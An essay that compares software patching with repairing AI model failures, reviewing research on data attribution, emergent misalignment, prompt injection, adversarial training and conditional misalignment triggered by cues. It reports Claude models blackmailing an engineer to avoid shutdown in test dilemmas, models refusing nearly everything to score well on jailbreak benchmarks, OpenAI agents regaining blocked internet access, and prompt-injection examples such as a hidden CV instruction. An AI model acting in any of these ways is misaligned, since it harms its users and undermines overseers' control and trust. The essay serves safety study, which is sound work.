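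The essay overstates the problem, because developers do sometimes find the source of a behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. From GPT-5.1 onward, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. The "Nerdy" personality, a style that users could select, accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times the rate in ChatGPT's other responses.

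OpenAI had trained the style by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs automatically and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the nerdiness score tended to be higher for outputs with creature words. OpenAI applied the score only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The company also found many creature words in the training examples for GPT-5.5. If earlier models wrote some of those examples, the tendency passed from one model to the next, much as the old font flaw passed from Adobe to Apple and Microsoft.

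Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a harmful behaviour in the model OLMo 2 to its training data, which its developers publish. The model refused certain harmful requests but complied about 7% of the time when the same requests ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It learned this from training on 378,341 pairs of responses, each with one response marked as better. In some pairs, the "better" response complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

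To find the pairs responsible, the researchers used the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. For each pair, they subtracted the average activations for the worse response from those for the better one, which gave a vector d. They computed a similar vector b for the unwanted behaviour, by subtracting the activations for the earlier model's refusals from those for the later model's harmful answers. Each pair then got a score:

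score = (b · d) ÷ (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

A score near 1 means training on the pair pushes the model towards the unwanted behaviour, and a score near −1 means training pushes the model away from it.

The researchers then changed 30,000 of the pairs, about 8% of the total, and repeated the training. Removing the pairs cut the rate of harmful responses to 2.9%, and swapping which response counted as better cut it to 1.7%. This is good evidence that the pairs caused most of the behaviour, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. But a cause spread over as many as 30,000 examples is very unlike one unchecked copy in a program, and some of the cause evidently lay outside those pairs. Few outsiders could run this test on a commercial model, because they would need its training data.

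Researchers can also look for a cause inside the trained model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied models that had learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They found that one pattern in the activations, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, controlled this behaviour more strongly than any other.

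*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested similar features in four open models. Adjusting a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. A search of a million web documents for the features' origin found stories about villains and domination. Further training on those documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. A developer who filtered out the villain stories might therefore remove text that resembles the feature without removing what produces the failure.

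### What does a repair change?

A code patch changes particular lines, so engineers can trace which parts of the program use those lines and check them for problems. They may still make mistakes, as Google did when its second "Infinity" patch added a vulnerability. Training, by contrast, can change a model's behaviour on any input.

Let L(x) measure how far the model is from giving the wanted response to email x. Let g(x) be its gradient, a list of numbers showing how quickly L(x) rises as each parameter increases. A training step of size η moves the parameters in the direction that lowers L(x) fastest. For another email y, the effect is approximately

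change in L(y) ≈ −η g(x) · g(y)

Suppose a model has only two parameters, η is 0.1 and g(x) is (2, 1). If g(y) is (1, 1), then g(x) · g(y) is 3, so the error on y falls by about 0.3. If a third email has the gradient (1, −4), its product with g(x) is −2, so the error on that email rises by about 0.2. The same step improves the responses to x and one neighbour but worsens the response to another, and the wording of the emails may not show which neighbour will improve. Real training takes many steps over many examples, but each step has side effects of this kind.

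Lohn and Hoffman give an example of how large the side effects can be. Attackers can fool an image classifier, a model that names what a picture shows, by adding noise that people barely notice. The winning entry in a competition to fix this needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. The attacks still worked more than half the time. A defence can also shift the weakness elsewhere. For example, stopping attackers from hiding a tank in a picture may make it easier for them to trick the classifier into detecting a tank where there is none.

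Cost is another obstacle. According to Lohn and Hoffman, OpenAI left a bug in GPT-3 because retraining the model would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Developers now have cheaper options. *AI Is Not Software* (2024) points out that they usually add further training or change the instructions, and leave alone the original training data and algorithm, which are the closest thing a model has to source code. A commenter on that essay objects that engineers also surround models with ordinary software that restricts what the models can do. Repairs to that software are patches in the usual sense, but they don't make the model itself easier to repair.

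Some researchers do claim to patch the model. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) place a short prefix of learned numbers before everything the model reads. For LLaMA-2, the prefix adds only 0.003% to the number of parameters. A company could distribute it like a software patch, sending it to customers between major releases and withdrawing it if it caused trouble. But because the prefix comes before every input, it can affect every response, and developers still have to test to find out which ones it has changed.

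Other methods edit only a single fact the model has learned. *Patcher* (2026) describes these methods as often too narrow to correct broad safety failures.

The goblin case shows the difference between treating a symptom and removing a cause. OpenAI eventually filtered the training data and removed the score that favoured creatures, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone understood the problem. For that model, the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the goblins. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins. The published account does not yet include results for a model trained entirely without the faulty score.

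### Variants and lookalikes

An engineer can usually check whether two software flaws are variants by reading the code. People testing a model more often call two inputs variants because the inputs are similar, such as an English prompt injection and its French translation. The model may fail on both for the same reason, but their similarity doesn't prove that it does.

When OpenAI searched its training data for other overused creatures, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Someone judging only by resemblance might well have suspected frogs before pigeons. Behaviors that look nothing alike can also be related. In the models that Wang and colleagues studied, insecure code and malicious advice were both connected to the same feature.

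One way to test whether two failures share a cause is to change the suspected cause and see whether both stop. The change has to be specific. If developers prevented the email assistant from taking any action, the French and English attacks would both fail, but this wouldn't show that they had worked for the same reason.

It matters whether failures share a cause because a repair can look much better on known failures than on the rest. Suppose testers have collected 20 failures of the email assistant. In 18 of them, the model obeyed a command because it appeared to come from the user's boss (cause A). In the other two, it mistook the end of an email for the user's own request (cause B). Failures that nobody has seen yet are split evenly between the two causes. Developers then repair A perfectly and leave B as it was:

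| Failures | From cause A | From cause B | Cleared by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 observed | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 100 unseen | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The 90% is the share of A among the failures the testers found. Testers can easily get a sample this lopsided, for example by copying whichever attack worked first.

Held-out variants don't automatically solve this. If the developers randomly set aside ten of the 20 failures before making the repair, those ten would include nine from A and one from B on average, so the expected result would again be 90%. They would need failures from people who used different methods. If they knew about both causes, they could instead report a separate result for each, 18 out of 18 for A and none out of two for B, and look for more examples of B.

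### Who or what finds the next variant?

Attackers search for variants of software flaws, as the group that kept returning to Internet Explorer did, and they search for ways around AI fixes too. But a variant can also appear in a model without an attacker, because users keep giving the model new kinds of requests. In OLMo 2, an ordinary word limit was enough to set off the harmful behaviour, and Xiao and Aranguri note that people add such limits all the time. The usual safety tests missed the behaviour because they present harmful requests on their own.

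Training can also push a model towards variants. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how this could happen in a system that searches for the highest-scoring action. Suppose an AI gets points for making people happy, and giving them heroin scores 10, cocaine 9.8 and telling jokes 6. The developers notice the heroin plan and subtract 100 points from it, so cocaine becomes the system's best option. If they penalise every drug the system might administer, it may pay people to administer the drugs instead.

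The argument depends on three conditions:

- the system searches for options that score highly
- there are too many options for the developers to list all the bad ones
- the score doesn't fully capture what the developers want

The second condition fails in noughts and crosses, where developers who wanted to keep the system out of the centre could check every square.

A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a LessWrong post, gives a real example from around 1980. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. It used warships as fuel tenders, which waited behind the battle and could swap places with damaged ships. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. According to Lenat, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed, and one was to have a damaged ship sink itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

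Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied on the Arbital page that developers seem unlikely to build a system that maximises a goal minus a list of penalties, because such a design "looks totally doomed" for many reasons. Judging by the reply he received, the disagreement appears to be about whether advanced AI systems will search for the maximum of anything over a wide range of options.

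The argument matters even if today's language models aren't such systems, because reinforcement learning already favours outputs that score well. If OpenAI had penalised the word "goblin" and kept the faulty score, training might have favoured trolls and ogres instead.

These sources of variants require different evidence. A random sample of real requests gives a fair estimate of how often the model still fails in ordinary use. Attackers look for the cases that the sample missed, so developers also need to know how much effort a successful attack takes. If developers keep training a model until it passes a test, the test becomes less informative, because training may have selected for failures that the test doesn't detect.

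### Does training teach the rule or the test?

Training has an advantage over a code patch because it can extend a repair to cases nobody wrote down. A patch to one function leaves related functions unchanged, so *ContraFix* (2026), a study of automatic vulnerability repair, recommends searching those functions when a repair passes its test but is incomplete.

The LessWrong post on learning patches describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its developers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they add a rule about blue vases. The post proposes treating these rules as examples from which the robot could learn not to break any vases. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of helpful generalisation when a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in their misaligned models.

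One commenter on the post is optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with an exception for every other colour. Another replies that this helps only if the simpler rule is the one developers want. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may be simpler than what they were trying to teach.

The email assistant has the same problem. If all its training emails are about invoices, a rule against obeying emails and a rule against sending invoices both produce the desired response every time, so the examples don't determine which rule the model learns.

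Training may teach the model to recognise tests. If test emails contain unusually blunt commands or come from invented companies, the model could learn to be careful only when those signs are present. It would then also pass on held-out variants written by the same team, while behaving almost as before in real use. A software patch that worked only during testing would need code to detect the test, which a reviewer could find. In a model, test detection could be spread over many parameters without any developer having intended it.

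### How sure can developers be that a repair worked?

Engineers can sometimes prove that a software repair works. If the program correctly checks the address before every memory copy, no message can make it write outside its buffer. But most patches come with tests and no proof, and the Safari bug returned despite a test. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* therefore overstates the reliability of software when it says that a fixed bug won't reappear, though a footnote reminds developers to write tests to guard against this.

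For a model's behaviour on open-ended text, developers usually have to rely on samples. If a model fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be around 1%. To show with the same confidence that a high-stakes failure happens less than once in a million cases, developers would need about three million tests without a failure. Even that result would apply only to situations like those in the tests, and an attacker can choose others.

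A repaired model may also be only partly fixed. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI flaws, notes that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. After Xiao and Aranguri's best repair, OLMo 2 still complied with 1.7% of the harmful requests they tested. Developers can call that a success or an open vulnerability, depending on how much harm each response could do.

This makes it hard to keep a catalogue like the CVE list. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes one for AI, called Common Flaws and Exposures. Whoever maintains it would have to decide when two reports describe the same flaw, which is already hard in software, where people can compare the code.

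Security teams can check which version of a program each computer runs and compare a patch's digital fingerprint with the one the vendor published. Lohn and Hoffman foresaw that these checks would stop working if a model adapts to each user, as a phone's face recognition may do. The problem is smaller for an online chatbot, because the company can update the model for all its users, though customers may still give it different instructions and tools.

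Lohn and Hoffman's claim that demonstrations of attacks are less useful to attackers has held up least well. They were thinking of cases such as a pattern painted on a missile launcher, which has to fool a camera from every angle, but someone attacking an email assistant only has to send an email. They recommended that researchers publish more working demonstrations, partly because these seemed less dangerous than in ordinary software, and that reason no longer holds for language models.

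### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous, while granting that the attacks look alike. A job applicant can hide an instruction in a CV to approve them for interview, and a recruiter's AI system may follow it, much as a database may run a command typed into a name field.

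A database can handle commands and data separately, and parameterised queries enforce that separation. A language model receives instructions and data as one text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers can mark the data, train the model to prioritise instructions, or try to detect attacks, but David C argues that these methods add a distinction that the technology lacks. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

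David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. He recommends that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. The assistant then couldn't forward invoices while reading a stranger's email, whatever the email said. If the remaining risk is too high, he says a language model may be the wrong tool.

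His premise supports the conclusion that nobody can currently guarantee that a model will resist prompt injection, but it doesn't show how often attacks must succeed. He is mostly cautious himself, writing that there is "a good chance" the problem will never be properly solved. He describes SQL injection as now rare in websites, although it was still common among the 2025 zero-days in business equipment.

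Two later papers agree that prompt injection resembles classical injection flaws. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats it as a modern form of them, because in both cases a system acts on input as if it were an instruction. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), from a team that found the attack early and first called it "command injection", also uses the comparison to describe attacks but calls it "a poor guide to mitigation". Separating these two uses seems right, because the comparison helps people recognise the attack, and the NCSC's objection is to expecting the same fix to work.

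A stronger claim appears in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), which offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. The argument has three parts:

- the model can't reliably recover where a piece of text came from
- untrusted text influences the same computation that decides what the model does
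- a finite amount of training can't guarantee the right response to every rewording

Even if the proof is sound, it rules out a perfect defence only for models built this way. The paper compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, which engineers contained through decades of partial defences and eventually memory-safe languages. It also calls for models with separate channels for instructions and data.

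Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) had already tried a step in that direction in *ASIDE*. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of all tokens that belong to data, much as a quarter turn moves the point (3, 1) to (−1, 3). The same word then has one representation in an instruction and another in an email. After ordinary training to follow instructions, models with this change separated instructions from data better and resisted more prompt injections, even without special safety training.

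ASIDE shows that developers can build some of the missing distinction into a model, so "inherently" may be too strong for future designs. But unlike a parameterised query, ASIDE offers no guarantee, because the model has to learn what the rotation means and can still get it wrong.

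## How far do AI fixes reach beyond the failures they were trained on?

AI fixes usually prevent some failures besides the ones developers trained on, but how many varies widely. In recent experiments, training aimed at a single test often did not improve results on other tests of the same failure. Training reached further when it aimed at several different tests or explained why the wanted behaviour was right. Some failures that seemed fixed returned when researchers changed a small detail of the prompt.

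The results also depend on how much the held-out variants differ from the training cases. Suppose developers trained the email assistant on 500 malicious emails. Another email by the same author is a close variant. The same command in a calendar invitation differs more, and a command in a web page that the assistant opens during a long task differs even more.

### Making new failures harder to find

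Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how long people needed to find a new failure before and after a repair. They built a filter for a system that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. The filter has to block any continuation in which a character gets hurt. The researchers treated each fictional injury that got past the filter as a stand-in for a high-stakes failure.

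The researchers used adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which a model fails and then training it on them. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter missed. A language model then paraphrased these descriptions, and finally the contractors used a tool that suggested word changes likely to fool the filter. After each round, the researchers trained a new filter on everything collected so far.

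A contractor working by hand needed 20 minutes on average to fool the original filter and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With the tool, the times were 13 and 26 minutes. In an eight-hour day, someone working by hand would therefore find about 11 failures instead of 24, which is a clear improvement but still far too many if a single failure is unacceptable.

The training fixed some failures, but most of those that remained had been there from the start. Inputs that fooled the final filter fooled the earlier versions nearly as often. The remaining failures did seem milder, though this judgement comes from one researcher who rated ten examples for each filter.

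A test on ordinary stories would not have shown the improvement. Among 100,033 typical continuations, 2,447 described an injury, and with strict thresholds the original and final filters each missed two of them.

The main weakness of the timings is that they depend on who is attacking. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the later filters, while the researchers found cases with clearer injuries using other methods. The filter had also been trained on the kinds of attack the contractors used to test it, so an attacker with a different approach might not need twice as long.

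### Training for a single test

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for fixes to ten kinds of failure. These included deception, prompt injection and compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded so that a model goes along with them. Each agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

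The scores came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test cases. Since models start from different levels, Chen and colleagues report how much of the remaining gap a method closes:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that resists 40% of attacks before training and 85% afterwards has gained 45 of the 60 points it was missing, so it has closed 75% of the gap. A negative value means the model got worse.

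In one experiment, the agents saw only their scores on a single prompt injection benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on another prompt injection benchmark. On a third, the figure was −11.9%, meaning the repaired model did worse than before.

Chen and colleagues then tried the same thing with jailbreaks. Three teams, each with eight agents, worked on different benchmarks. The median agent's best method closed 24%, 69% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. On benchmarks a team had not worked on, its winning model scored about the same on average as the untrained model.

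The agents could not have memorised the test cases, but each could try many methods and keep whichever scored best. This favours methods that suit one benchmark's style of attack, even if nobody intends it.

A model can also get a high score on a jailbreak test by refusing nearly everything, which is like repairing the sign-up page by rejecting every name. On one benchmark, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected because they made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. The most extreme model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

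*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in Anthropic's own models. In earlier tests that used fictional dilemmas, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios built like those tests, in which the assistant always behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

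Better-written responses to the same kind of scenario lowered the rate much further. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out audits, where an automated system tests the model in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such fixes risky because they make a failure harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. They still think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak.

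### Training for several tests

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring the hardest benchmark.

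For each failure, the researchers held out another benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. It had to involve the same mechanism as the other benchmarks but come from a different source or use new scenarios. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, have different mechanisms, so a test of one could not serve as the held-out test for the other.

This is close to the idea of a software variant. However, the researchers judged the mechanism from the models' behaviour and did not trace it inside them. The distance between training and held-out cases also differed from one failure to another:

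| Failure | What the agents worked on | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Text adventure games and one other test | Other games from the same collection |
| Hallucination | Claims that a source document doesn't support | A different dataset, on whether summaries are accurate |
| Prompt injection | Commands planted in ordinary text | Commands planted in the output of an agent's tools |

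For all ten failures, the method with the best training-time score also improved the held-out result. Selected methods also produced gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are much better than the single-benchmark results, and they cover some fairly distant variants, such as the move from ordinary text to tool use.

Chen and colleagues also audited the repaired models with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents new situations and talks to the model being tested. An AI judge then rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The repaired models did better for almost every failure. For two failures, the researchers report scores for several methods:

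| Failure | Untrained model | Method near the middle of the ranking | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The prompt injection repair moved the audit rating 86% of the way from 8.7 to 1, the best possible score. The deception repair moved its rating only 28% of the way from 7.5 to 1, even though the best deception method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents could see. Audit ratings and benchmark scores aren't on the same scale, but a developer who saw only the benchmark result would probably have expected a much better audit rating.

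For both failures, a method in the middle of the ranking did about as well in the audit as the top-ranked one. The small models may have already learned all they could from the benchmarks, or they may have reached their limit. Chen and colleagues also note that four methods per failure are too few to rule out slow, steady gains. One of the weakest deception methods left the model with an audit score of 8.1, worse than with no training, although it had made some progress on the benchmarks.

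The main confound is that the repaired models became worse at following instructions. Their scores on an instruction-following test fell after the repair for each of the ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including prompt injection. Any one of these drops could be chance, but all ten scores fell. The check for side effects would only have caught drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A model that is worse at following instructions in general will also follow fewer planted ones, which could explain part of the repaired models' resistance to prompt injection.

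Test awareness is another possible confound. In separate experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model show more signs of recognising the audit. Their check relied on what the model wrote, so it could have missed a model that recognised the audit without mentioning it.

In one of those experiments, an agent used about 2,400 training examples to raise the audit-based alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had spent about 60 hours improving the score on that same audit, so the result doesn't show how far the fix extends beyond it.

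### Teaching the reasons

Discussion of the reasons for the wanted behaviour in training examples can matter more than how closely the examples resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated new responses to their test-like scenarios, with extra instructions that led the model to discuss its ethics and values. They then trained the model on these responses without the instructions. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to about 3%, while training on responses that merely avoided the bad action reduced it to 15%.

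The next dataset looked quite different from the test. In it, a user describes an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant faces no dilemma itself and takes no action. Training on this dataset reduced misbehaviour on the original test about as much as training on the largest set of near-copies did, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The model trained on it also did best in the broader audit.

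This is strong evidence that a fix can reach cases unlike its training data. It is weaker evidence that the choice of dilemmas made the difference, because Claude also compared each advice response with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, and rewrote the response. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to apply the same rewriting to the near-copies and run the same audit.

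A toy experiment at Anthropic shows more directly how reasons can determine what a model learns. Researchers first trained two models on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, then trained both on identical examples of those preferences. When asked about art, transport and other subjects that the examples did not cover, each model gave answers that matched the values in its own documents.

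Developers could explain to the email assistant whether they mean a rule against obeying emails or a rule against sending invoices. They can also choose examples that fit only one of the rules.

The best deception method in Chen and colleagues' study trained the model to correct false statements in a prompt and accept true ones. Training only on false statements might have taught the model to contradict everything, so the study's agent made pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. To succeed, the model had to pay attention to whether each statement was true. For the email assistant, a similar pair might contain the same request to forward invoices, once from the user and once in a stranger's email.

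Explanations can help even without examples of the behaviour being tested. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or similar traps. The fix reached well beyond its training material but didn't eliminate blackmail, and the researchers recommend combining such documents with examples of good behaviour.

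Better examples may not be enough if the training method can't use them. Chen and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Agents that could choose any data but had to use the simplest form of training closed at most 4.5% of the gap. When they could also choose the method, they reached 26.4%. These figures come from the benchmarks the agents were working on, so they don't measure how far the fixes reached beyond them. The agents also couldn't use a stronger model to write examples, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the quality of the writing made a large difference.

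### Failures that come back with a cue

Wang and colleagues reported a repair that appeared to fix the root cause very efficiently. They trained a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code for another 35 steps, with four examples in each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% when the examples were secure code, and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice, which had nothing to do with the original problem.

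The repair seems to have been incomplete. On a wider set of questions, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in another domain may mainly stop the problem from spreading, while training in the original domain reverses more of what the model learned. They had created this failure themselves with a short period of training, and they warn that others may be harder to undo.

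In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also trained models on insecure code, then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models behaved well on the standard questions, but misaligned answers returned when the prompt also asked for the answer to be formatted as Python code. The questions still had nothing to do with programming, but the format resembled the insecure code in the original training.

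Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar effect. These are the rates of misaligned answers when 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversations:

| Model | Usual questions | Same questions with the code format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |

The code format could make answers odd for other reasons, but those can't fully explain the result, because the rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code in the training data. A topic can also act as the cue. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone who was bored on a road trip.

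Such a failure can easily escape a random test. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains the cue and the model fails on 22.3% of those. The overall failure rate is

0.001 × 0.223 = 0.000223

or about one in 4,500. A test with 1,000 random requests would find no failure about 80% of the time. But someone who knows the cue would find one within a few attempts.

Developers might be able to detect this kind of hidden failure by looking inside the model. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and malicious examples, the "toxic persona" feature became more active once 5% of the examples were malicious, although the model gave no misaligned answers to their test questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for the code format. The two teams used different mixtures, so the comparison is loose, but the feature's activity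 may have been a sign of a problem that the usual questions missed.

Dubiński and colleagues also studied inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training its own models. Developers add a sentence to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as one saying that the model may cheat on a coding task. They hope the model will associate the behaviour with that sentence and not adopt it more widely. Inoculation prompting worked on the usual questions, but sentences of a similar form brought the misbehaviour back, even some with the opposite meaning. The problem became smaller but did not disappear when the model had written the training responses itself or when the data included reasoning.

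The fixes still have some value because they often removed misaligned answers to ordinary questions and made such answers less frequent when the cue was present. The experiments were small and the failures artificial, but real training data would also mix accidental bad examples with a large amount of good material.

A cue can be as small as a name. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in one of their tests when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect that part of the safety training applies to the character called Claude, and that the model otherwise draws on what it learned from text about AI systems, including science fiction. In a possibly related result, Vetter and colleagues found that training that caused misalignment in other models also weakened features connected with the models' identity as assistants.

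The results with code and fish show that developers looking for variants need to test the model in the context where it learned the bad behaviour, as well as in the new languages, formats and tasks they would naturally try.

### Does safety carry over less well than skill?

Fixes that make a model behave safely may generalize less well than fixes that help it complete its tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this is partly because safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than task completion does.

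Suppose a drone has to fly to a target. If nothing is in the way, moving the target by a metre hardly changes the shortest route. But if there is a danger zone in the way, the same move may switch the best route from the left side of the zone to the right. A model trained on only a few targets can probably predict the route to a new one when the way is clear, but it may choose the wrong side of a danger zone.

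The Lipschitz constant measures how abruptly the right behaviour can change. If f(a) is the right behaviour for task a, it is the largest value, over all pairs of different tasks a and b, of

|f(a) − f(b)| ÷ |a − b|

A larger constant generally makes f harder to learn from examples. For a simple class of control problems, Slutzky and colleagues prove that the constant can be far larger when the system must also withstand the worst possible disturbances. The proof does not cover language models.

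Other experiments used a simulated drone and a language model that performed customer management tasks. Each model learned by imitating a teacher. On the training tasks, imitating a safe teacher was about as easy as imitating one that ignored safety, but on new tasks it was considerably harder.

However, the researchers measured how closely the model matched its teacher, not how often it caused harm. A drone could take a different route from the safe teacher's and still avoid the danger zone. The result supports the claim that safe behaviour is harder to copy on new tasks, but we can't infer from it how many more accidents to expect.

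A repair aimed at skill can reach beyond a handful of failures. In *Harness-R1* (2026), a language model reads ten failures of an AI agent and changes the software that surrounds the agent. The researchers did this separately for online shopping, household tasks in a text-based simulation and work with databases. The changes raised the success rate on 1,270 other tasks by 8.9 percentage points. But those tasks came from the same three benchmarks as the failures, so they were fairly close variants. The experiment also didn't measure safety for comparison.

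Kutasov and colleagues give a simpler reason why safe behaviour may not carry over, at least for Claude. Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. The good behaviour the models learned in chats did not fully carry over to tests in which they could send emails and take other actions.

The researchers added tool descriptions to the chat training and made the instructions more varied. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were no help with them, yet misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell substantially. So at least part of the difficulty came from a lack of variety in the training, which developers can correct.

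### One path or the root cause?

The experiments range from fixes that blocked little more than the tested path to fixes that seem to have changed something more general:

| Fix | Result on held-out cases | Closest kind of software patch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection training for one benchmark | Little or no gain on two others | Blocks one path |
| Training on near-copies of the blackmail test | No gain in held-out audits | Blocks one path |
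| Adversarial training of the injury filter | New failures take twice as long to find | Blocks several paths |
| Harmless conversations after insecure code | Misbehaviour returns with the code format | Blocks the usual paths and leaves the cause |
| Training for several benchmarks | Gains for all ten failures, but uneven audits | Partial repair of the cause |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | Large gain on a very different test, and better audits | Nearest to a root-cause repair |

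The last column is a judgement based on behaviour. With software, an engineer can identify the faulty code and show that it is gone. The earlier experiment on OLMo 2 came closer to this than any in the table, because the researchers changed the suspected cause.

Variety helps, because a method that has to work on several benchmarks can't rely on the quirks of one, but it doesn't guarantee that the cause has gone. In the experiments on insecure code, the harmless conversations were numerous and varied, but they contained nothing that resembled the original code. The model could learn to behave well in conversations and still behave badly on prompts that looked like code. Wang and colleagues' repair with secure code might do better here, because it corrects the model in the context where the problem began. Dubiński and colleagues' repair used only conversations, so it doesn't show whether secure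 code would work better.

Whether more training can remove the cause of a failure probably depends on what the cause was. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of Claude's training had encouraged blackmail, but rejected this explanation, partly because misbehaviour became less common later in training. They concluded that the safety training had not covered such situations. If they are right, adding the missing training dealt with the root cause. In the insecure code experiments, the model had learned the bad behaviour from particular examples, and good examples added later had to compete with what it had already learned.

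This would explain why a small dataset worked so well in one case and 10,000 examples left a gap in the other. But the experiments also differed in their models, data and tests. A better comparison would apply the same repair to two models with the same visible failure, one that learned it from bad examples and one that was never trained on such situations.

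## Have repaired AI systems failed again in closely related ways?

Yes, this has happened in at least two well-documented cases, both at OpenAI. A way of stealing data through ChatGPT returned in a new form about seven weeks after OpenAI fixed it. Agents that the company was testing regained internet access two days after a repair cut it off. Each time, OpenAI had blocked the known route, but the model kept doing what had made that route dangerous.

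### A data leak in ChatGPT

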